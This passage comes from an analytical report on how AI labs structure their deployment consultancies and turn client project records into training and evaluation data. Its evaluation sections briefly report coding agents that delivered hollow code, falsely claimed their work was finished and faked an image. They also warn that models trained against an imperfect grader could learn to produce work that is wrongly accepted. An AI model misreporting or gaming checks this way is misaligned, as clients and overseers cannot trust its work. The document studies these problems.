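| 17.5% a year, compounding, if investors pay in $0.8bn at the start of each year | $2.66bn |

The third figure is $4bn × (1.175⁵ − 1). Axios' wording also fits the first row, but that row works out to only 3.3% a year, and private equity firms are unlikely to have bargained for such a low minimum. An annual rate is much more likely, which puts the promise between $2.7bn and $5bn.

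DeployCo can't earn that return from fees at its present size. The second row works out at $700m a year, or $3.5m of profit from each of 200 people. The return would have to come from a rise in DeployCo's value, from profit on model use, or from OpenAI itself. Activant Capital notes that a lab could sell model use to its own services company at cost, which would give that company lower costs than any independent firm. If OpenAI did this, it would also move profit from its own accounts to DeployCo's, where it would count towards the investors' return.

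The promise could push DeployCo towards quick revenue because it makes waiting expensive. Suppose DeployCo has one free team and two uses for it. The team could build the claims system again for a second insurer. With the reused parts from the first job, this would cost $1.28m, sell for $2m and bring in $0.72m this year. Or the team could stay with the first insurer and trace which design choices caused later faults. That would earn nothing now, but suppose it made DeployCo's later projects $1.2m more profitable in five years' time. The present value of that gain depends on the return that DeployCo has to earn each year, r:

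value today = $1.2m / (1 + r)⁵

Discounted at 8% a year, the lessons are worth $0.82m today, so the team should stay with the first insurer. At 17.5%, they are worth $0.54m, so the team should move to the second. At that rate, the lessons would have to bring in $1.61m, more than twice the immediate profit, for DeployCo to choose them.

Much of what the team learns might not add to DeployCo's own income. If OpenAI's researchers used the findings to train a better model, OpenAI would earn more from all its customers, including those DeployCo doesn't work with, and DeployCo's investors would have no direct claim on that income. The cap on investors' returns also makes them less interested in projects that are unlikely to succeed but would be very profitable if they did, since they would keep only part of the gains.

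The argument has a weak point, however, because investors with a guarantee from OpenAI receive their 17.5% whether DeployCo hurries or not. The cost of slow learning then falls on OpenAI, which controls DeployCo, also benefits from better models, and could decide that the lessons are worth paying for. No public evidence shows that the guarantee has changed DeployCo's choice of projects, and OpenAI has other reasons to want money soon. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), it told staff to concentrate on short-term revenue rather than on gaining users, and DeployCo would be under that pressure even without a promise to investors.

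### A standalone venture

Anthropic put less of its own money into its venture, Ode, and probably has less control over it. Ode has $1.5bn in commitments. Anthropic, Blackstone and the private equity firm Hellman & Friedman promised $300m each and Goldman Sachs $150m, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). The other $450m comes from the remaining backers. If ownership followed the money, Anthropic would hold 20%, but the partners haven't published the split, and Anthropic may have received extra shares for contributing its name and engineers. No guarantee like DeployCo's has been made public.

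In its July launch announcement, Hellman & Friedman (2026) called Ode "a standalone company". Ode's staff came mainly from Fractional AI, which three former colleagues started in 2024. Fractional AI had already worked for companies in Blackstone's portfolio. Two of its founders now run Ode, and some Anthropic engineers work alongside them. In August, Ode bought another consultancy, Casper Studios.

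Ode's independence doesn't seem to extend to its choice of models. Fractional AI was to end an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when it joined the venture, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). The consultancy, which had been able to offer clients OpenAI's models, now builds around Anthropic's Claude. Blackstone has put $300m into a business that exists to spread Claude, although an investor like it might prefer its companies to use whichever model is cheapest.

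More is publicly known about Ode's clients than about DeployCo's. Le Fil IA reports that by November Ode was working with several dozen companies, about half of which belonged to its investors. Most pay a fixed fee and own the resulting software. One client, LogicGate, which makes software for managing risk and compliance, paid a few million dollars for an AI agent that helps set up new customers. The agent cut setup time from 120 days to 90 or fewer, and LogicGate now sells it to other companies. In CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, Ode says its work with Casper Studios for a company called Sphera reduced bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70%. That figure is harder to interpret than LogicGate's, because a percentage of bottlenecks has no obvious meaning.

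Ode would like clients to pay for results, but fewer than 10% pay a performance bonus. Ode and the client must first agree on how to measure the gain and what to compare it with, so they negotiate these terms after the client has signed, once an exploratory phase has produced some data. The bonus usually depends on the operating profit of one division, which can change for reasons unrelated to the software. Some Ode executives had proposed buying shares in clients instead, but Blackstone's staff preferred bonuses.

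A supplier that depends on bonuses has to keep track of what happens after launch. With a fixed fee, Ode has less reason to find out whether the insurer's clerks still use the claims system a year later. The shift towards bonuses could therefore give Anthropic better information about which systems worked, if Ode shares it and the clients agree.

The European consultancy that Anthropic is setting up with Hg will have hubs in London and Berlin, according to *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

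### A stake in the client

OpenAI went further in December 2025 by taking a stake in Thrive Holdings, whose businesses use OpenAI's systems. Thrive Holdings buys and builds businesses that it expects technology to transform, and it began with accounting and IT services. OpenAI (2025) announced the stake and said it would place research, product and engineering staff inside Thrive Holdings' companies. It did not disclose the size or price of the stake, and it mentioned no cash payment. OpenAI appears to be contributing its staff's work and its models in return for the stake.

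Unlike a fee, a stake makes the lab money by rising in value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI owned 10% of an accounting firm and its engineers saved the firm $2m a year. If buyers value such firms at eight times yearly profit, the firm becomes worth $16m more, and OpenAI's share is $1.6m. The first claims system earned the lab only $0.4m in fees. But OpenAI would receive the $1.6m only when it sold its stake, and a bad year for accountants could wipe out the gain.

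This arrangement rewards long-term work more than the others do, because an owner benefits for as long as a system keeps working, and benefits again when the same system works in the next accounting firm. Thrive can also require all of its firms to adopt the system, so the engineers don't have to spend a long time looking for a willing manager.

It is also the only one of these ventures in which OpenAI has publicly promised to send researchers to the client's offices. Joshua Kushner, who founded Thrive Holdings, said that its businesses offer "real-world data that can help improve models on specific tasks". The arrangement has since produced an AI system for tax work, but Thrive and OpenAI haven't published enough about the equity stake to show whether it has paid off. Kushner's investment firm, Thrive Capital, is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so the two sides may have agreed on terms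 that an unrelated company wouldn't get.

### Partners and the cloud companies

Consultancies and systems integrators offer far more people than any lab's own venture. SiliconANGLE reports that Deloitte's agreement with Anthropic covers more than 470,000 staff and KPMG's covers 276,000. PwC has promised to train 30,000 people on Claude. But most of these people will use the model in their own work, and few will build systems for clients. Anthropic also has a $100m programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at clients and partners by the end of 2027, about 60 times the number of engineers at Ode. That target is a better guide to future capacity than the staff totals.

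OpenAI has a similar plan. It is spending $150m on a partner network that includes Accenture, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, according to Wallstreetcn. IBM, another member, intends to certify thousands of consultants and engineers. Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Greiner that such alliances are becoming "table stakes", meaning that every serious competitor needs one but none gains an advantage from it.

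The partner pays the salaries and often knows the client's industry better than the lab does. It can also work with more than one lab. IBM, for example, has teamed up with Google Cloud on a multibillion-dollar campaign for Gemini Enterprise (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). An insurer that hires IBM may therefore get a more balanced comparison of models than DeployCo would give it. But the lab learns less from such a project, because IBM's engineers report to IBM and have no particular reason to tell OpenAI's researchers where the model failed.

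A partner may also become part of the lab's own venture. Casper Studios was an official Anthropic services partner in June and belonged to Ode by the end of August. Other partners could see this as an opportunity, or as a sign that Anthropic's venture will compete with them for the best engineers.

Microsoft and Amazon have chosen to supply engineers themselves. Tauschek thinks Microsoft had an early advantage because it could quickly provide thousands of engineers. Both companies sell cloud computing and offer models from several labs. They earn money on the computing whichever model the client picks, so they have less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to insist on a particular model. According to CRN, Microsoft and Amazon present their engineering teams as a complement to partners.

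### Conditions that favour each structure

The table compares the arrangements as they stood in the second half of 2026.

| Structure | Control | Capital | Engineers | Rival models | Link to the lab's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team (OpenAI) | Lab | Lab pays for everything | About 140 | Very unlikely | Direct |
| Controlled company (DeployCo) | Lab, with investors on the board | Over $4bn; OpenAI's own commitment is $0.5bn, with an option on $1bn more | About 200, probably without Northslope | Unlikely | Through in-house engineers on loan |
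| Standalone venture (Ode) | Shared with investors, exact split unpublished | $1.5bn, including $0.3bn from Anthropic | About 160 | Unlikely | Through Anthropic engineers on its teams |
| Stake in the client (Thrive Holdings) | Thrive | Unpublished | OpenAI staff, number unpublished | Not stated | Direct, with researchers on site |
| Partners (IBM, Accenture, KPMG) | Partner | Partner pays most of it | Thousands in training | Often possible | Weak |

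An in-house team is the best choice while the lab is still finding out what to build. The first claims system for an insurer would suit such a team, because perhaps a fifth of it is reusable and the model's mistakes on it are new to the researchers. Once ten insurers want the same thing, the lab can't hire fast enough, so a controlled company makes sense if outside investors will pay for it on terms the lab can afford. A guaranteed return of 17.5% a year is expensive if the new engineers spend months waiting for suitable clients.

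A lab with less cash to spare can share the cost and control of the business with investors, as Anthropic did. This works best when the investors own many companies that need the service, and Ode's client list suggests that its investors do. But the co-owners may want profits in a year when the lab would rather focus on learning from the work.

Buying a stake suits a group of similar businesses whose owner can make them all change. It would not suit the insurer, because its shareholders are unlikely to give up part of the company for a claims system. Using partners makes sense for work that many firms already know how to do, and for clients that want to combine models from several labs.

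A lab can also use several structures in turn. OpenAI's own engineers could build the first claims system, DeployCo the next three, and IBM's consultants the hundred after that. Each group would find it easy to hand over the reusable code, but might find it harder to pass on the reasons behind it. An IBM consultant who didn't know why the system groups storm claims by district could remove that feature, thinking it unnecessary.

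## Recording what the client wants and whether the work is accepted

An IBM consultant who wondered why the claims system groups storm claims by district could find the reason in the engineer's early notes from sitting with the clerks, if anybody had kept them. Such notes are part of the project's service records, meaning everything a project leaves behind, from the first message to the last bug report.

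Public code repositories contain far more finished code than any one supplier could collect, and many also contain bug reports and arguments about proposed changes. But programmers write most of these reports and arguments for other programmers. A public repository rarely shows what a paying client first asked for, what the engineers had to learn to understand the request, or which designs the client rejected.

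### One change request and its records

The insurer's system should record each claim once. Suppose that three months after launch the head of claims writes, "We keep getting duplicate claims. Please block them." The engineer finds 60 recent pairs of claims with the same policy number and date of loss, and reviews them with a clerk. Most come from customers who phoned first and later filled in the web form to send photographs, so blocking the second claim would lose the photographs. Some pairs are separate claims, because one policy can cover a fleet of vans and a hailstorm can damage two of them on the same day. The clerk adds that customers may take up to two weeks to send the form.

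The specification now reads: "If two claims share a policy, an insured item and a date of loss, and arrive within 14 days of each other, the system moves the second claim's documents into the first." The engineer's first version requires a clerk to confirm each merger in a pop-up window. The clerks reject it because after a storm it would interrupt every other phone call. The second version merges the claims automatically and lists the mergers for a clerk to check at the end of the day. The insurer tries it on last month's claims and accepts it.

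| Record | In this case | What it can become |
|---|---|---|
| First message and specification | "Please block them", and the rule for merging | A request paired with the specification it led to |
| Questions and answers | Four facts missing from the message: keep the documents, compare the insured item, allow 14 days, don't interrupt calls | Facts that a simulated client gives only when asked |
| Acceptance criteria | Two damaged vans stay two claims | Hidden tests |
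| Clerks' judgements | 60 pairs, each marked as duplicate or not | An evaluation set and a scoring guide |
| Rejected and accepted versions | The window and the end-of-day list | A preference pair, which tells the training procedure which of two answers people preferred |
| Sign-off | The insurer accepts the second version | An outcome label, a later fact attached to earlier work |

Some of these conversions can teach a model the wrong thing. The figure of 14 days isn't in the first message, so a model trained to write the specification from that message alone would learn to make up a plausible number. The training example has to include the conversation between the message and the specification. The preference pair also has to include the clerks' reason, because otherwise a model could learn to avoid confirmation windows everywhere, even before a large payment, where the insurer would want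 one.

Hidden tests can be too strict, because engineers tend to write them around their own solution. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *UserSWE* that such tests may reject a patch that does what the client wanted but in a different way. Their system can rewrite a test to fit another valid solution, and it accepts a patch that passes the rewritten test. For the insurer, it would be simpler to test which claims and documents end up in the database, whatever the engineer named the functions.

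A scoring guide covers what tests can't check, such as whether a new clerk would understand the list of mergers. OpenAI's field engineers already collect such expert judgements. For a European semiconductor company, they had the client's experts label evaluation sets before development began, according to ZenML. The labels included the 20 or more actions, in order, that a human engineer takes to trace a bug. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* makes the engineer responsible for agreeing "clear acceptance criteria" with the client. The work therefore normally produces these records, whether or not anyone trains on them.

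### Grading the questions a model asks

To turn the insurer's request into a graded task, a researcher restores the code to its state before the change and gives the model only the first message. The model can explore the system and question a simulated client, which is a second language model that has the four missing facts. It then submits a patch, and the hidden tests check it.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks in this way, half of them software repairs and half database queries. From each task they removed or blurred three to five facts that nobody could guess. Their simulated human gives a fact only if a question aims directly at it, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". For training, they set a reward for the questions alone:

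reward = 0.3 × (useful questions) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + share of missing facts found

The insurer's request has four missing facts, so four attempts at it might score as follows.

| Attempt | Questions | Facts found | Reward for asking | Could the patch be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks duplicates at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Asks well but never learns about the phone calls | 5 | 3 | 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45 | No |
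| Asks about everything | 24 | 4 | 1.2 − 2.0 + 1 = 0.20 | Yes |
| Asks only what it needs | 4 | 4 | 1.2 + 1 = 2.20 | Yes |

The penalty stops a model from asking the client too many questions, but it ranks the third attempt far below the second, whose patch the clerks would reject. Answering twenty-four questions might take a clerk at the insurer an hour, while a wrong design could waste a week of an engineer's time. A lab with records of real projects could estimate both losses and set the penalty to match, but without such records, 0.1 is a guess. It would also make sense to add the result of the hidden tests to the reward, so that the model is rewarded for using the answers well.

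Even this simple reward worked. When Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others, it asked better questions and finished more tasks. It also got better at asking about software after training only on databases, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned a general ability to notice missing information. But 30 tasks is a small test, and a model that starts out asking poor questions has the most room to improve.

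### How well current models find missing requirements

In April 2026, the best model in HiL-Bench was Claude Opus 4.6. With three tries and the chance to ask questions, it solved 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks, compared with 91% and 69% when it had all the facts from the start. Scores are now much higher. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3, apparently as percentages of tasks solved. Part of the rise probably comes from changes in the test, because Opus 4.6's overall score also rose, from 24% to 38.3. Labs may also have practised on similar tasks, and 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public. But the top scores are about double Opus 4.6's on the same leaderboard, which is too large a difference to dismiss.

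A supplier's record should include what the engineer looked at before talking to the clerk, because a transcript of their conversation would leave out the search that prompted the questions. In one of the April experiments, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks when it had access to the database, but 11% when it had only the written request and the chance to ask. The insurer's engineer likewise had no reason to ask about vans until some turned up in the 60 pairs.

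In HiL-Bench, one well-informed person answers every question, which makes it easier than a real project. *SWE-CoWork*, a benchmark published in November, puts the model in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the model starts with about 200 words of introduction, and on average six colleagues hold the decisive requirements for a task. Faisal's *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (2026) reports that some of these requirements conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check the requested change, but completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 tasks, respectively.

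The two results are more consistent than they look. If a task had six requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all six in about 7.5% of tasks (0.65⁶). Real requirements aren't independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation illustrates why a client's sign-off on a whole change is a much stricter standard than the share of tests passed, and why getting slightly better at finding requirements could lead to much more finished work.

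Models also seem to have trouble telling which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an operator knew facts that the request left out. Only some of these facts changed the best plan, though all were worded similarly. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions picked out the important facts only slightly better than chance. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact at the start.

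Sometimes the client asks clearly for the wrong thing, as when the head of claims asked the engineer to block duplicates but wanted one complete file per loss. *XYBench* (2026), from the research institute Ai2 and several partners, tests this with 8,115 questions. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, five models included a solution to the real goal in 59–71% of their answers but focused on it in only 35–41%. The best human answers focused on it 55% of the time. When the models had to choose between two existing answers, they picked the one focused on the real goal 71–84% of the time. They could therefore recognise a better answer more often than they wrote one, and preference pairs should help in that situation.

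### Simulated clients

Training needs a simulated client because the insurer's clerks can't answer thousands of practice attempts. Replaying the recorded conversation doesn't work either, because the clerks' complaint about the confirmation window makes no sense if a new model never builds one.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) dealt with this by recording users' reasons instead of their lines. From each of 89 real sessions between users and coding agents, the researchers extracted what the user wanted, how the user judged the work, and what led to each request. Under this method, a simulated clerk would complain about interruptions only if the new design interrupted somebody. To test it, they ran each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that had annoyed the real user and one told to avoid them. If the simulated user is realistic, the agent that avoids those actions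 should score better. It did in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Three rival simulators reached 51–56%.

The replies from Kim and colleagues' simulated user were less convincing. A model rated them 53 out of 100 for similarity to what the real user wrote, barely above the 51 for a simulator that had the user's actual later messages. In 52% of the replays, Kim and colleagues' simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. The simulator with the actual messages had a worse fault for a client, because in 96% of its replays it at some point went along with whatever the agent had done. A model that practised with such a client would learn that almost any work is accepted.

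Simulated people can also be too helpful. Zhou collected 79 sessions with 19 human participants and found that after receiving a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. A real clerk might write "this is no use for fleets" and expect the engineer to work out why. Zhou used the human sessions to adjust the simulated operator, which then replied more like the participants. A supplier with years of client messages could do this on a much larger scale, using messages from people who had a stake in the answer.

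Tencent has already done something close to this with programmers. Wu and colleagues, who work on its Hunyuan models, studied how developers express themselves in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant that Tencent uses internally. About 53% of the sessions that changed code began with a clear description of a fault and no theory about its cause. The rest were vague, offered a theory, or both, and the theory was sometimes wrong. UserSWE tests models on 72 tasks with a simulated developer who follows these patterns and changes manner from one message to the next. Hidden tests run after every turn. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in a single turn (31.9%), but GPT-6 Astra solved the most by the eighth turn (81.9%). A lab that compared models only on their first answer would therefore choose a different model from a lab that let the client reply.

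Tencent used the records to test models, and the paper reports no training on them. The sessions also came from developers, who can usually describe a fault better than an insurance clerk can.

Clients could use such simulations too. When Kim and colleagues replayed 16 people's sessions with three different agents, 14 of the people changed their ranking of the agents. An insurer that kept its messages and its reasons for rejecting work could test a rival lab's model on last year's change requests before renewing a contract.

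### Sign-off and payment as labels

Signing off has consequences for the client, especially if payment follows, so the insurer should think harder about it than a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. That makes sign-off an attractive label, but its usefulness depends on how much work it covers. The insurer's $2m payment for the original system covers thousands of decisions, without identifying which were good. Separate approvals for the 400 changes a year provide much more information about each piece of work.

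Even so, clients sometimes approve poor work and reject good work. If the insurer wants the merging rule in place before the winter storms, it may accept a version that loses large photographs and hope for a fix later. If it stops selling fleet insurance halfway through, it may reject a correct change that it no longer needs. If 80 of 100 changes are good, and the insurer accepts 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, it will accept 12 bad changes and reject 4 good ones.

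| | Good work | Poor work | Share with a misleading label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 12 | 12 / 88 = 14% |
| Rejected | 4 | 8 | 4 / 12 = 33% |

At these invented rates, training on a third of the rejections would teach a model to avoid good work. A supplier could remove many of these errors by asking the client for a one-line reason with each decision and leaving out rejections that mention a change of plan. It could also record which changes the client later reopens. OpenAI's advertisement lists a low rate of reopened work as one measure of a successful deployment.

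Recording the client's reasons doesn't help when the client can't see the defect. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents to a user's requirements, and none came close to delivering everything. The failures included code that looked complete but did little when it ran, systems that handled only the cases the builder could see, and unsupported claims that the work was finished. A client who tried the demonstration cases would probably have accepted some of this work. Training on that approval would reward the model for a good demonstration. The hidden defects may appear only after release, as faults or high maintenance costs.

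Payment by results avoids part of this problem, because a system that does little won't raise profits. But the bonus arrives late and, like Ode's, depends on many things besides the software. This makes it better evidence of whether a project was worth doing than of whether a particular patch was good.

### Tests on paid freelance work

Researchers have used records of paid work to test models for almost two years. In early 2025, an OpenAI team released *SWE-Lancer*, a benchmark of over 1,400 software tasks from the freelance site Upwork that had paid more than $1m in total. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experienced engineers checked the tests for each programming task three times. In the management tasks, the model had to pick the best of several technical proposals, and its answer was correct if it matched the original manager's choice. Claude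 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, and the tasks it passed had paid about $403,000 in total. The benchmark used prices to weight the tasks, and used the tests and the managers' choices to judge whether the model had succeeded.

In *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), three human evaluators compare a model's work on a project with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed scoring guides, but work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. With the broader question, evaluators agreed 94% of the time. The 240 projects range from architecture to animation and took people 29 hours on average. Most came from freelancers, who sold the researchers the brief, the client's files and the finished work for an average of $41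 per project.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The highest scores are now 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard doesn't yet include newer models such as Fable 5.2. Part of the increase comes from a more generous set-up. The original limit was $30 of computing per project, while Fable 5 had $150. In the new runs, a second agent also criticised the work before submission, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

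The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with a model, as training on acceptance would require. It adjusted the automated judge until it accepted about 3% of older systems' work, the same rate as the human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of its approvals were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model beside it was crude. A judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The automated judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could help compare versions of a model. Using it as a reward would be dangerous, because training would favour work that it wrongly accepts.

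None of this covers a project like the insurer's. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to the client and back-end programming, which is work on the parts of software that users don't see. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks in this and two similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't imply full automation of the jobs.

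A company can get closer by grading models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and applied the standards they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the points in the scoring guide. The share of work Epoch AI would have accepted could be lower, since a report that meets two thirds of the requirements is usually sent back to its author.

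## Recording maintenance work and failures after release

The insurer accepted the rule for merging duplicate claims after testing it on one month of old claims. That test couldn't reveal a mistake that appears only in a storm week, or one that makes the next engineer's job harder. The supplier finds such mistakes during maintenance, which accounts for 60–80% of software's lifetime cost, according to older literature cited in *SWE-CI* (2026).

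### Signals that appear after release

| Signal | Example | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | A clerk can't find a customer's photographs | The code has a fault | Busy features attract more reports |
| Incident | Claims intake stops for two hours | How much a fault costs | The cause may be a network failure |
| Reversed change | Engineers restore last week's version | The change did harm | The insurer may only have postponed a product |
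| Hours for the next change | A one-line rule takes two days | The earlier code is hard to build on | The new rule may be hard in any code |
| Survival | 90% of the lines remain after a year | Nobody needed to replace them | Perhaps nobody uses them |

Version control records reversals and survival automatically, and most teams already keep bug reports. The other two signals take more effort to record, because engineers have to log their hours against a particular change and the insurer has to estimate what an outage cost it.

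### Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

Suppose a clerk reports on 3 March that photographs are missing from some merged claims. Any of several hundred software changes could have caused the problem. Engineers and researchers often look for the cause with the SZZ algorithm (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005). The algorithm works backwards from the repair (Risse and Böhme, 2026, *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*).

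1. Find the fix. On 10 March an engineer submits change 310, whose description mentions the clerk's report.
2. List the old lines that the fix deleted or altered. Change 310 replaces three: one that copies documents between claims, one that limits file size, and one that writes to a log.
3. Look up which change last touched each line. Version control has a command for this, called "git blame". It returns change 212 of 10 December for the copying line, change 260 of late January for the size limit, and change 305 of 5 March for the log.
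4. Filter out false matches. Change 305 came after the clerk's report, so it can't have caused the fault. Change 260 only altered the spacing of its line, so the search continues to the change before it, which is 212 again.

Change 212 introduced the merging rule. It now gets an outcome label, "caused a fault within 90 days", because the report came 83 days later.

According to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), SZZ's date filter keeps a change made after the report if it was a partial fix or caused another fault. A later variant added the filter for spacing and comments. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists other variants that ignore merged branches or changes that reorganise code without altering what it does.

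SZZ has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. For example, it finds no cause if the merging code never checked for very large photographs and the fix adds that check. Lyu and colleagues cite data from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in which 17.47% of fixes only add lines. In another 7.20% of cases, the fault began in a different file from the fix. Filters can also discard true causes. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) found that ignoring changes to comments and configuration made the results worse on the Linux data, because developers there sometimes identify such changes as the cause of a fault.

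### How often the tracing is wrong

Measuring the errors requires fixes for bugs whose cause is already known. Linux developers have named the faulty change in many of their fixes since 2013. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) searched other projects for fixes in which developers had named the cause, then checked the results by hand.

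Risse and Böhme measured the precision and recall shown in the table. Precision is the share of blamed changes that were at fault, and recall is the share of faulty changes that the method found.

| Method (precision / recall) | Linux kernel | GitHub, C and C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ, 2005 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.58 |
| LLM4SZZ, 2025 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.48 |
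| Simple-SZZ-Agent, 2026 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.60 |

The original method is wrong about more than half of the changes it identifies as the source of a fault. Risse and Böhme's agent is simple and does much better. It gives a language model the fix and the history of every file that the fix touched. The model picks out short phrases, such as the name of a function, and searches the old changes for them, so it can also handle fixes that only add lines. On 100 Linux fixes published after the model's training data ended, the agent found the change that introduced the fault 87 times, at well under a dollar per fix. In four of the 13 failures, the fault had started in a file that the fix didn't touch.

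The insurer's supplier makes 400 changes in a year and links 24 of them, or 6%, to a fault within 90 days. If it used the original SZZ and the Linux error rates applied, only about 12 of the 24 would have actually caused a fault. Those 12 would be 60% of the faulty changes, and the other 8 would be among the 376 labelled clean. With the 2026 agent, about 20 of the 24 would have caused a fault, and the supplier would miss about 5 other faulty changes.

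The agent may do worse on a commercial project than on Linux, whose developers describe their fixes carefully. When Risse and Böhme hid these descriptions from an earlier version of their agent, its combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Engineers who write vague descriptions such as "misc fixes" therefore make the supplier's future training data worse.

### A reward that includes later costs

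Once the supplier has linked faults to changes, it can combine the signals into one number:

reward = a − (C + w × H) / V

Here a is 1 if the client accepted the change and 0 if not, C is the cost of incidents traced to the change, H is the number of hours it added to later maintenance, and w is the cost per hour. Dividing by V, the value of the change to the client, puts large and small changes on the same scale.

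The two patches for the grace-period bug show how this differs from a reward based on tests. One patch contains the 30-day figure once, and the other contains it eleven times. Suppose the repair is worth $3,000, an engineer's hour costs $100, and the insurer again extends the period to 45 days.

| Patch and what happened later | a | C | H | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure stored once | 1 | $0 | 0 | 1.00 |
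| Eleven copies, and the next engineer finds them all | 1 | $0 | 9 | 0.70 |
| Eleven copies, and the next engineer misses one | 1 | $4,500 | 15 | −1.00 |
| Insurer rejects the patch | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The formula gives different scores to the first three rows, which tests would score alike, and ranks the accepted patch that led to an incident below one that the insurer rejected. But the second and third rows describe identical code, which scores 0.70 or −1.00 depending on how careful the next engineer was. A lab would therefore need many such cases before the average score was informative.

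Incident costs also vary widely. If an incident over one weekend cost the insurer $300,000, the change that caused it would score −99 and outweigh almost a hundred perfect changes. A lab would probably cap the penalty, but then the model would learn to treat a disaster as no worse than a moderately expensive mistake.

### Waiting for the label

If a lab waits 90 days for a label on a code change, it may have replaced the model that wrote the change by then. Reinforcement learning works best on a model's own recent attempts, and the new model may make different mistakes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for coding systems that learn from experience: acting early means relying on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows better checks but delays the benefit.

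A company could avoid the delay by training a grader on old labels to predict whether a new patch will cause a fault. Researchers already build such predictors, and Lyu and colleagues list defect prediction among the main uses of SZZ. The grader could score new attempts within minutes, but it would also learn SZZ's mistakes, and a model trained against it might produce faulty patches that the grader rates as safe.

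The labels for the newest work also come in late. If the 400 changes are spread evenly through the year, about 99 of them are less than 90 days old on 31 December. Suppose the supplier adopted a new model 60 days ago and its changes are as fault-prone as before. They have been in use for 30 days on average, so if faults appear evenly over the 90 days, only a third have appeared. The supplier counts a fault rate of 2% instead of 6%, and the new model looks three times as safe. To avoid this error, the supplier can compare changes at the same age. It can also use survival analysis, a method from medicine, to count each change only for the days the supplier has observed it.

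### Dividing the blame

Many faults have more than one cause. Suppose a later change lets brokers upload claims in bulk, and the photographs vanish only when the merging rule handles those claims. Removing either change would have prevented a $4,500 incident. If the supplier assigns each change all the damage that its removal would have prevented, the total comes to $9,000. If instead either of two bugs would have lost the photographs on its own, removing just one would have made no difference, and the same rule assigns no damage to either.

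The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared cost, works in both cases. It adds the changes in every possible order and assigns each one the average damage that appears when it is added. Here that is $2,250 per change in both cases. The method takes a lot of work, though, because somebody has to rebuild the system with every combination of suspected changes and try to reproduce the fault. Ten suspected changes make 1,024 combinations, and some incidents can't be reproduced at all.

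The same difficulty arises within a single change. A coding agent may take more than a hundred steps to produce a patch, and labeling the patch as the cause of a fault doesn't identify which step was wrong.

### Code that nobody uses

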